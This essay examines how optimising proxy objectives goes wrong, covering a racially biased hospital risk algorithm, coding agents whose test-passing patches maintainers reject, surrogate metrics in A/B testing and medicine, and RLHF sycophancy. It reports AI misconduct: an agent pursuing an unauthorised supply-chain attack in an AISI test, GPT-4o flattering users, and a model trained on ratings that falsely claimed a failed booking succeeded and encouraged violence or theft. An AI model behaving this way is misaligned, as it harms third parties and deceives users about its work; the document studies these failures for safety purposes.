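Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so they use commercial software to find the patients who will need the most care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product, using its risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital, along with their insurance claims and health records. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile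 of risk for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

The software didn't use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median risk score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. A team that checked only how well the software predicted costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

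Obermeyer and colleagues then compared patients with the same score on measures of health, which the software had never optimised. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. The gap arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. This was partly because they faced more barriers to care and trusted the health system less. Untreated illness costs an insurer little, so predicted cost largely omits untreated need.

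The study contains two estimates of what a correction would do, and they answer different questions.

| How patients reach the top 3 per cent | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Original software | 17.7% |
| Simulation that removes the health gap at the cut-off | 46.5% |
| New algorithm trained to predict total cost | 14.1% |
| New algorithm trained to predict active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

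In the simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The result shows the size of the problem, but a hospital couldn't run this procedure, because it relies on illnesses recorded during the year the software has to predict. The bottom two rows compare algorithms a hospital could use. They had the same data and training method and differed only in the *label*, the quantity each one learned to predict. Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It also reduced the selected group's share of all costs from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent, so the new algorithm looked worse by the old standard.

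According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the manufacturer used data on more than 3.5 million patients to confirm the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted costs with predicted health, and this label removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

Expert judgement was already part of the process, but it corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9 per cent. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, so doctors' judgement doesn't explain the whole difference. But the doctors saw only patients the software had flagged, which is a good reason to hide scores from reviewers in step 3 and to include some low-scoring cases.

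The first step of the audit might have been enough here if it had included asking who needs care and doesn't get it. Researchers had known for at least two decades that less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same need. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now tells developers to ask whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The repaired label needs the same scrutiny because a count of chronic conditions still misses undiagnosed ones.

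### Tests and maintainability

Automatic tests can check that a new function returns the right values, but they can't easily check whether the next programmer will understand it. Developers who train or evaluate a coding agent on tests alone are therefore likely to leave out maintainability, which is how easily people can change the code later.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two standards directly. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent passed the projects' tests 38 per cent of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR staff reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged that none was ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed the projects' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar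 faults, and two had other code quality problems. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a pull request that had passed, on tasks that had taken the original developers 1.3 hours on average.

The agent hadn't seen the tests, so it couldn't have written code to trick them. Pull requests that failed the tests had these softer faults at similar rates, which suggests that passing was uninformative about quality. A trade-off, in which higher test scores came with worse code, would be a more serious problem, but four passing cases are too few to tell which of the two occurred.

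A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is closer to the blind review in step 3. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automatic tests. Four active maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, for 95 of those problems. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34 per cent therefore counts as 50 per cent.

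Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for style or for ignoring the project's standards. Others broke other code or didn't solve the problem, which the tests were meant to detect. Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* says that some tests in the original SWE-bench were so specific that they could reject correct fixes.

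Differences between models complicate the idea that training on tests lowers quality. Compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 produced more patches whose only fault was poor code quality and fewer that failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. METR found weak evidence that acceptance by maintainers was rising more slowly than test scores, but the result depended on which models METR included. The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

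Newer models still fall short on harder tasks. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software company's blog post, describes a benchmark for which the AI company Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write criteria for whether they would merge a change. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest on the hardest subset, with 13.4 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with METR's, because the tasks are different and the score covers only Cognition's hardest ones.

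### When output doubles

A company can run steps 4 and 5 on its own records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer using AI. The company reached it ten months later. The added pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces.

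The obvious warning signs didn't appear. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by extra bug fixes within two weeks. But the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold and reviewers only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

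Reviewers' attention was thus the scarce resource, and the target did not account for it. It is unclear whether the code suffered. He and colleagues note that their quality measures miss defects, outages and maintainability, and a reversal requires somebody to notice a fault. Other evidence is mixed. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) cites earlier work in which projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor sped up in the short term but accumulated *technical debt*, shortcuts that make later changes harder. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no loss of maintainability when other developers later extended code written with AI assistance.

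Another useful check is to measure output closer to what users receive. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Adopting the full range of AI tools raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of code changes, by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and the number of software releases by 30 per cent. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't.

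Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains mainly to stages that still depend on people, such as review. They can't tell whether the unused apps are poor or just undiscovered, so their results aren't evidence that AI lowers quality. The choice of measure still matters, because a manager who counted commits would report a gain six times as large as one who counted releases.

### What the user means and what the prompt says

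For someone using a finished agent, the written objective is often just a prompt. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, treat the user's intent as the true objective and the prompt as its proxy. They call the resulting failures reward hacking "in userspace", to distinguish them from failures during training. The gap between intent and prompt contains requirements the user never stated, constraints they took for granted, and alternatives they had already rejected without writing down why.

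Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program fast. A human engineer making an ordinary effort would probably keep the code readable, because speed and good engineering tend to go together. An agent that pursues speed much harder may produce code that nobody can maintain. A request to maximise *test coverage*, the share of the code that tests execute, can likewise lead to tests that run every line without checking anything.

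Belenky and colleagues mainly build a lightweight detector for such behaviour, but they also suggest asking what the task left unspecified that made hacking the best response. That question is more useful for an audit, since each detected hack then points to a missing requirement or a faulty check. Their data come from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of recorded attempts at command-line tasks. Its creators instructed agents to find exploits, so the collection shows which gaps exist but not how often agents would use them unprompted. Asking an agent to cheat is therefore a good way to run step 3 before release.

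The comparison between a prompt and a reward function has limits, because a reward function determines a score, while a prompt is a message that its reader can interpret. Someone who asks for a fast program also gives the reader some evidence about what else they would want.

### Treating the objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) formalizes this idea. Designers write a reward function with particular situations in mind and check that it produces good behaviour there. The system should therefore treat the reward function as evidence of what the designers want in those situations, and remain unsure what they want in others.

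Let $\phi(\xi)$ be a list of features of a course of action $\xi$, such as how many squares of grass a robot crosses. The true reward is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights $w^*$. The designer supplies proxy weights $\tilde w$ after considering a training environment $\tilde M$. The method assumes that designers are more likely to choose proxies that lead to good results in that environment:

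$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)$ is the behaviour of a system that optimises the proxy in the training environment, and $\beta$ is how reliably the designer picks a good proxy. Bayes' rule then gives the system's beliefs about the true weights:

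$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\,P(w^*)$$

In the paper's main example, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer never thinks about it. Every possible weight on lava explains the designer's choice equally well, so the system's beliefs about lava do not change.

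A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it if it maximises expected reward. Suppose the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and a short cut across one square of lava saves effort worth 2. The short cut has an expected value of 2, so the robot takes it. A robot that plans for the worst plausible case goes round, because the short cut could lose 8. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues therefore combine the method with risk-averse planning, and in their simulations the robot avoided lava much more often than one that took the reward literally.

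Later work has mostly tried to get more information from the designer. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to choose between candidate reward functions, selecting the questions that would give it the most information. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the system infers one that is consistent with them all. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), the system looks for environments in which the current reward might fail and shows them to the designer before deployment. All three methods help with the audit's second step, because people find it easier to judge a specific case than to list everything they value.

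The original method has serious limits for large systems. The features must already distinguish lava from grass, and calculating the formula's normalising constant requires comparing the proxy with every other one the designer might have written. Risk aversion also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. More importantly for long-term and soft goals, the method assumes the designer judged the training environment correctly. If a content feed slowly damages its community in the setting its designers had in mind, the system will infer that they accepted the damage, even though they couldn't see it.

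### Knowing a consideration and acting on it

Capable language models can help with the first two steps by quickly drafting lists of affected groups and unacceptable trades. Unlike the lava robot, a model starts with detailed information about what people dislike. One trained on millions of code reviews, for example, has learned that maintainers want documentation. The lists will still lack whatever isn't written down, such as an agreement within one team, so models don't make this work unnecessary.

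But a model can know about a consideration and still give it too little weight, as with the vase in the box-moving example. An incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests this can happen. In July 2026, while testing the hacking abilities of AI agents with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, the institute's staff discovered that some agents had carried out potentially harmful activity against real people and organisations. One model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack, an attack through software that other people rely on.

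AISI examined the causes of the attack in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the title of which describes it as an alignment failure. A model capable of pursuing such an attack could probably also explain why it is harmful. If so, the incident suggests that a model's correct answers about harm are weak evidence of how it will behave during a task. However, the test conditions were unusual, and one incident can't show how often models ignore what they know in ordinary work.

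People also leave out considerations that are already known. Research had already documented the link between race and medical spending when developers chose cost as their label, but that knowledge did not affect the scores because nothing in the objective depended on it.

An auditor can test for the gap by asking a model whether a particular tradeoff is acceptable, then giving it tasks in which making that tradeoff would raise its score. If the model approves of the tradeoff and makes it, it is probably missing information, which a clearer prompt or a better description of the users may supply. If it condemns the tradeoff but makes it anyway, more explanation is unlikely to be enough, and the designer needs to change what training rewards or restrict what the model can do.

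## Estimating long-term effects from short-term data

An audit cannot detect a harm that hasn't happened yet, so a team that cares about slow outcomes has to predict them from early data or run an experiment long enough to observe them. Prediction often works and takes much less time and effort, but it is least reliable for some of the changes most likely to do slow damage.

### How the long term drops out of training

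Training data often omits delayed outcomes because of the *label window*, the period after an event in which engineers record what happened. For example, a shop's engineers might count a recommendation as a success if the customer buys the product within seven days. If the customer buys it on day two and returns it on day twenty, the recommendation still counts as a success. The engineers could wait thirty days before labelling anything, but their newest training data would then always be a month old, and a shop's stock and customers change in a month.

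In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, training usually consists of *episodes*, and nothing that happens after an episode ends can affect that episode's reward. A coding agent's episode may end as soon as the tests have run, months before another programmer struggles to change the code. A chatbot's episode may cover a single conversation, so advice that the user regrets a week later can score as well as advice that turns out well.

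Within an episode, *discounting* reduces the weight of later rewards. The system maximises

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Discounting keeps long sums finite and tends to make learning more stable. But with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 1,000 steps away has a weight of $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. A harm at that distance must be about 23,000 times larger than an immediate gain to offset it. With $\gamma = 0.999$ the weight would be 0.37, so a choice that looks like a technical detail can decide whether the harm counts at all. Raising the discount factor has a cost, though, because a system that plans far ahead can be dangerous in other ways.

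Even an effect with full weight in the objective may be too weak to learn from. If 1,000 recommendations contribute equally and independently to a user's decision to stay or leave, each explains a thousandth of the variation in that decision, and the learning algorithm has to separate its effect from those of the other 999. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a similar problem in measuring the long-term effects of advertising at Google. These were often much smaller than the immediate effects, so a seasonal shift in the immediate effects could hide them completely.

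A short horizon can cause harm even if the objective omits nothing else. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) studied software that tunes the *learning rate*, which sets the size of each adjustment while a neural network trains. A full training run takes a lot of computation, so such software usually evaluates a setting by the network's error after about a hundred steps. Learning rates chosen this way were too small by several orders of magnitude, and training sometimes became extremely slow.

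The reason is clearer if the error is pictured as a long, narrow valley whose floor slopes gently down to the best solution. Large steps make progress along the floor, but random noise also throws them up the steep sides. Shrinking the steps stops this bouncing and lowers the error at once, but it also nearly stops progress along the floor. Over a full run, it is better to keep the steps large and shrink them at the end, even though the error is higher in the meantime. In the simplified problem that Wu and colleagues analysed, a one-step horizon does no harm if there is no noise, or if the valley is equally steep in every direction. It does harm only when early progress reduces later progress, much as optimising a proxy harms an omitted attribute only when the two conflict.

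### The surrogate index

Companies usually try out a change with an A/B test, which shows the new version to a random group of users and the old version to the rest. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Tests on these platforms typically last between three days and three months, but the companies care about results over quarters or years. To estimate those results, they use *surrogates*, early measurements that predict a later outcome.

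*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several surrogates into one forecast of the late outcome. The method needs two datasets. The first consists of past records with both these early measurements and the late outcome, and need not include anyone who experienced the change being tested. The second comes from the experiment and includes who received the change and their early measurements, but not the late outcome, which hasn't happened yet.

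The analyst starts with the past records and fits a model that predicts the late outcome $Y$ from the early measurements $S$ and from background facts $X$, such as a person's age or earlier behaviour. The prediction is the *surrogate index*:

$$\mu(s, x) = E[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x,\ \text{past records}\,]$$

The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the two groups. If the experiment assigned people at random, the estimated long-term effect is simply

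$$\hat\tau = \overline{\mu(S, X)}_{\text{changed}} - \overline{\mu(S, X)}_{\text{unchanged}}$$

where the bars are group averages. This equals the true long-term effect, apart from sampling error, under three assumptions:

- *Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same background, who received the change has nothing to do with how they would have fared anyway. Random assignment guarantees this.
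- *Surrogacy* means that the early measurements contain everything the change reveals about the late outcome. If two people have the same background and the same early measurements, knowing which of them received the change doesn't help to predict their late outcomes.
- *Comparability* means that the early measurements predict the late outcome in the experiment exactly as they did in the past records.

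Surrogacy fails if the change can affect the outcome without going through the surrogate. For example, smaller school classes may raise pupils' later earnings by improving social skills that test scores don't capture. Using several surrogates helps, since each may cover a route that the others miss. But Athey and colleagues prove that these two data sets aren't enough to check whether the assumptions hold, because they include no one whose treatment and late outcome are both known. A team has to justify the assumptions using its knowledge of the product, or wait until at least some late outcomes arrive.

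### An invented example

A company sells a budgeting app by subscription and wants to know how a redesign will affect retention, the share of users who still subscribe after a year. In its past records, predicted retention rises by 0.10, or ten percentage points, for each standard deviation of sessions in the first two weeks. It falls by 0.15 for each standard deviation of complaints. In a two-week test, the redesign raises both sessions and complaints by 0.2 standard deviations. The effect on the index is

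$$0.10 \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.15 \times 0.2 \;=\; 0.02 - 0.03 \;=\; -0.01$$

A team that tracked only sessions would launch the redesign, but the index predicts that the redesign will lose one subscriber in a hundred. The team can use the index to calculate the long-term effect instead of arguing about which measure matters more.

Now suppose the redesign also makes the app's tax estimates slightly worse. Subscribers notice only when they file their tax returns months later, and then another four in a hundred leave. The true effect is −0.05, but the index is still −0.01 because the bad estimates changed neither sessions nor complaints in the first two weeks. If the team fixes whatever caused the complaints and repeats the test, the index rises to +0.02. The company then launches the redesign because the index is positive, even though the true effect is −0.02.

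A larger test would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. Sigerson and colleagues warn that surrogate estimates often have much narrower margins of error than direct measurements of the long-term outcome. The surrogate margins account for sampling error but not for the possibility that an assumption is false.

### How well the forecasts perform

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. The programme had assigned welfare recipients at random, and researchers had followed them for nine years. In Riverside, it raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. Without using that result, Athey and colleagues built an index from the records of 13,725 people in three other places and applied it to Riverside's early data.

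| Quarters of early data | Forecast from the index | Forecast if the early effect simply lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
| 3 | 4.2 points | 10.4 points |
| 6 | 6.1 points | 11.7 points |
| 12 | 6.5 points | 10.8 points |

With six quarters of data, the index was nearly right. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice the true figure, because the programme's benefits faded. But the index was far too low after one quarter, and someone running a new programme wouldn't know how many quarters to wait. The data also failed a statistical test of comparability at six quarters, so the close match may be partly due to errors that cancelled out. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

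The largest published check of launch decisions comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues looked back at 1,098 new versions of the company's personalisation algorithms. They predicted each version's effect on a measure over 63 days, using only that measure's values from the first 14 days. They then checked whether these predictions would have led Netflix to the same decisions as the full 63 days of data, if it launched every version with a statistically significant benefit.

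The two decisions agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Of the versions that would have been launched based on the forecast, 79 per cent also had a significant benefit at 63 days, and none turned out to be significantly harmful. Using the forecast would have identified 65 per cent of the versions that should have been launched. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing some good ideas is acceptable. They estimate that Netflix would need to run 53 per cent more tests to make up for the ones it missed, while shorter tests could make room for up to four times as many tests.

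Together with the other two rates, the 95 per cent figure implies that only about one version in ten should have been launched, so a rule of never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90 per cent of the time. The test was also fairly easy because the 14 days of early data were part of the 63-day average being predicted. Although 63 days is long for an A/B test, it is short for a subscription. The study supports using two weeks of viewing to forecast two months of viewing, but it doesn't show that viewing can forecast a different kind of outcome, such as whether people are glad they watched.

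*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), from a later Netflix project, estimates the total gain each of several launch rules would have produced across 123 past tests. The comparison favoured a new combination of early measures, which Netflix adopted and had since calculated for 257 tests.

Google's long-run advertising experiments dealt with the harder problem of users slowly changing their habits. People who keep seeing poor advertisements learn to ignore all advertisements. To measure this, Hohnhold and colleagues gave one group of users a changed system for months while another group kept the old one, then gave both groups the same system. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what the users had learned.

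This design gives no answer until the end, so the researchers added a third group. Each day they drew a new random sample of users from the old system and showed them the changed system for that day only. They compared these users with those who had used the changed system for months. Both groups saw the same system on the same day, so the difference between them showed how much the long-term users' habits had shifted.

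Google used such studies to build a model that predicts the long-term shift from early measures. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the main driver of the shift was the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked on. Google later halved the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues say this was good for both users and the business. A short test might well have favoured more advertisements. But each data point took about three months to produce, so Google had very few to build the model with. Hohnhold and colleagues warn that with so few data points, the usual checks can seriously overstate a model's accuracy.

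### When early and late effects disagree

Most of the workshop's participants didn't think effects commonly change from good to bad over time. They often found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, an early reading of the same measure. They also suspected that published work exaggerates reversals, because reversals make better stories. But they said reversals are more likely with changes to how a system judges content quality, aggressive attempts to raise revenue in games, and some pricing tests.

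Two of the examples that Sigerson and colleagues collected involve content quality. Facebook weakened the quality terms in its ranking formula for a random group of users, mostly those that guarded against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. YouTube instead lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or sensational. Watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but within three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. A team that relied on early activity would have made the wrong choice in both cases.

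A low error rate across all tests therefore gives little assurance when an objective omits a soft goal such as quality. Many product changes barely affect quality, so forecasts can be right about nearly all of those and still be wrong about the changes that do affect it.

Forecasts from ordinary usage records can also be wrong because people who use a service heavily this week tend to stay longer for other reasons, such as having more free time. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 2025 study of a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, which compared the experiment's results with estimates from non-experimental data. The non-experimental estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even after elaborate statistical adjustments. In Pandora's advertising tests, effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

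Learning the relationship from past experiments avoids much of this bias but can introduce another. If a test group happens to contain unusually keen users, both its early and late results will look good. Across many tests, these chance differences create a strong correlation between early and late effects, even if none of the changes did anything. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then compare early effects in one half with late effects in the other. The workshop's participants preferred surrogates learned from experiments, but few platforms have run enough long experiments. With so few, a check may also lack the statistical power to detect that a surrogate has failed.

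### A better marker and more deaths

Medicine has used surrogates for much longer, and one of its trials is the standard example of how they can mislead. Many patients have extra heartbeats after a heart attack. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains that these beats can degenerate into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Drugs that suppressed the extra beats therefore seemed likely to save lives.

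The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. It randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only after confirming that a drug suppressed their extra heartbeats, so treatment had improved the early marker in every patient compared. The researchers stopped the trials of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients taking them were dying. In the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent) (Journal Watch, 1991).

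The extra beats may well have been a sign of danger, but suppressing them didn't remove the danger, and the drugs did harm that the beats didn't reflect. About two-thirds of the deaths were due to arrhythmia, the problem the drugs were meant to prevent. In *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, the biostatistician David DeMets writes that a surrogate must both predict the clinical outcome and capture every effect the treatment has on that outcome. The extra beats met the first requirement but not the second, which is the medical version of the surrogacy assumption.

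Medical researchers still use surrogates because measuring the real outcome takes longer. NIH, the US government's medical research agency, notes that surrogate trials are also easier and cheaper, and typically need fewer patients. The arrhythmia trial exposed the error because it counted deaths and gave a similar group of patients a placebo, but most software changes never get a comparable test.

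### Why optimising a surrogate can break it

A surrogate is a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. In the budgeting app, complaints used to fall because engineers fixed faults, which also led people to stay. If the company now hides the complaint form and complaints fall by 0.4 standard deviations, the index rises by 0.06. Retention doesn't improve, and it may get worse because the company no longer hears about faults. Comparability fails here even though the old records were accurate.

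Athey and colleagues give a similar example with advertisements. If the past records come from informative advertisements, clicks predict purchases, because people click when they want the product. A misleading advertisement attracts clicks from people who don't want it. Adding time spent on the seller's website as a second surrogate reduces the error, though an optimiser could learn to inflate that too. One workshop participant described a case in which use of a product on day 7 had predicted use on day 60 in past tests, so a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise day-7 use, but day-7 use would no longer predict day-60 use in the same way.

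Averages can also mislead when people respond differently to a change. Imagine a service with 90 loyal users who would never cancel and 10 users who are close to cancelling. A change leads each loyal user to spend ten more minutes a day on the service and each of the others to spend five fewer. Average use rises by 8.5 minutes, but the only users who might cancel now like the service less. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) calls this the surrogate paradox and shows that it can occur even if the change affects retention only through use. In this example, an unrecorded trait, loyalty, affects both how much people use the service and whether they stay. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method that accounts for such hidden influences, but no method can recover an effect that doesn't appear in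 the early data.

Strong optimisation makes all of these errors more likely to matter. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams usually end tests early when the effects are very large, so the remaining long-run experiments cover mostly moderate changes. An optimiser searches for changes with large effects, and there is little evidence about what those changes do in the long term.

The surrogacy assumption is especially hard to satisfy for permanent changes. The standard method assumes that a change affects the long-term outcome only through what the early measurements capture. But a new ranking algorithm keeps affecting users after those measurements end, so by month six a user has had months of exposure that the first two weeks of data couldn't reflect. This matters less if the early effect stabilises quickly, and more if users slowly learn or lose a habit.

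Surrogates can still be useful as objectives. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tests a surrogate index by using it to decide which customers should receive an intervention. After the first month, the index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. However, Sigerson and colleagues note that the study had little power to distinguish a policy based on the index from one based on the true outcome. An optimiser also has far fewer ways to distort the measure when choosing who gets a fixed offer than when writing new content.

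A team that optimises a surrogate should keep a random group of users on the old version long enough to observe the real outcome. Even a few such experiments can show whether the surrogate's forecasts are still right. The team should also refit the surrogate when it tests a type of change that wasn't in the past data, since a surrogate learned from notification tests may be very misleading for ranking tests.

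### What direct measurement takes

Some outcomes have no trustworthy surrogate, so researchers have to measure them directly. One example is whether everyday use of AI assistants makes people lonelier. A rating of how well an assistant answered a question doesn't record whether the user would otherwise have asked a friend.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

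Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). The 14-day group also reported more in-person contact and more social support, with no significant change in time spent working. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally ask an AI. Zhao and colleagues found no significant effect on emotional state or broader psychological well-being.

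Two weeks after the 14-day experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Differences in people's sense of competence and autonomy had also appeared, though neither was significant on day 14. If these later results are right, a study that stopped then would have missed part of the effect.

The evidence has clear weaknesses. In the main study, 86 per cent of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74 per cent of the one-day group, and only 442 people answered the later follow-up. Among those who completed the main study, 81 per cent of the 14-day group and 92 per cent of the one-day group fully complied. Participants knew their group, and those who complied received $80 for 14 days or $5.71 for one day, which may have affected their answers. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most were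 probably under-represented. Zhao and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, three times the effect they found during the two weeks, so the estimate is imprecise.

The experiment compares using AI assistants with largely not using them, and every participant who used ChatGPT had the same commercial product. Because it doesn't compare training objectives, it also can't show whether training for short-term approval causes loneliness, or whether an assistant trained on a different objective would reduce it.

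To test an objective, a company would have to randomly assign people to assistants that differ only in how it trained them, then measure loneliness months later. With two equal groups, a simple comparison needs about 3,100 people in total for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations at the usual significance level. The difference between two versions of an assistant is probably smaller than the difference between using an assistant and not using one. If the effect were half as large, the study would need about 12,500 people. That is a large sample for a university but a tiny fraction of a popular assistant's users, so the main difficulty for the companies that train these systems is waiting months for the results.

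## Rewarding later outcomes instead of immediate reactions

A forecast of long-term effects can stop a company from launching a harmful change, but it affects what a system learns only if it becomes part of the training reward. Chat assistants have mostly learned from signals collected long before such effects appear. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose which of two answers they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the assistant is trained to score highly on that model. People usually judge the answers right after reading them, before acting on them.

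### Training for approval

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o's training combined several rewards, and an update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. A new reward can have this effect even if it is useful on its own, because it reduces the influence of the others. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI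 said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the users who tried the model in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only these vague doubts to weigh against the positive results, and it released the model. It has since committed to blocking launches over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

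OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment, and the post includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data. OpenAI's staff recognised the problem within two days of completing the release, so a short test that measured sycophancy could probably have found it. The missing attribute was therefore a soft goal at least as much as a long-term one.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies what happens when user ratings are the only reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. In one task, a user asks the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded,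 or to question whether the user should travel at all. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage violence, drug use or theft if the user wanted encouragement.

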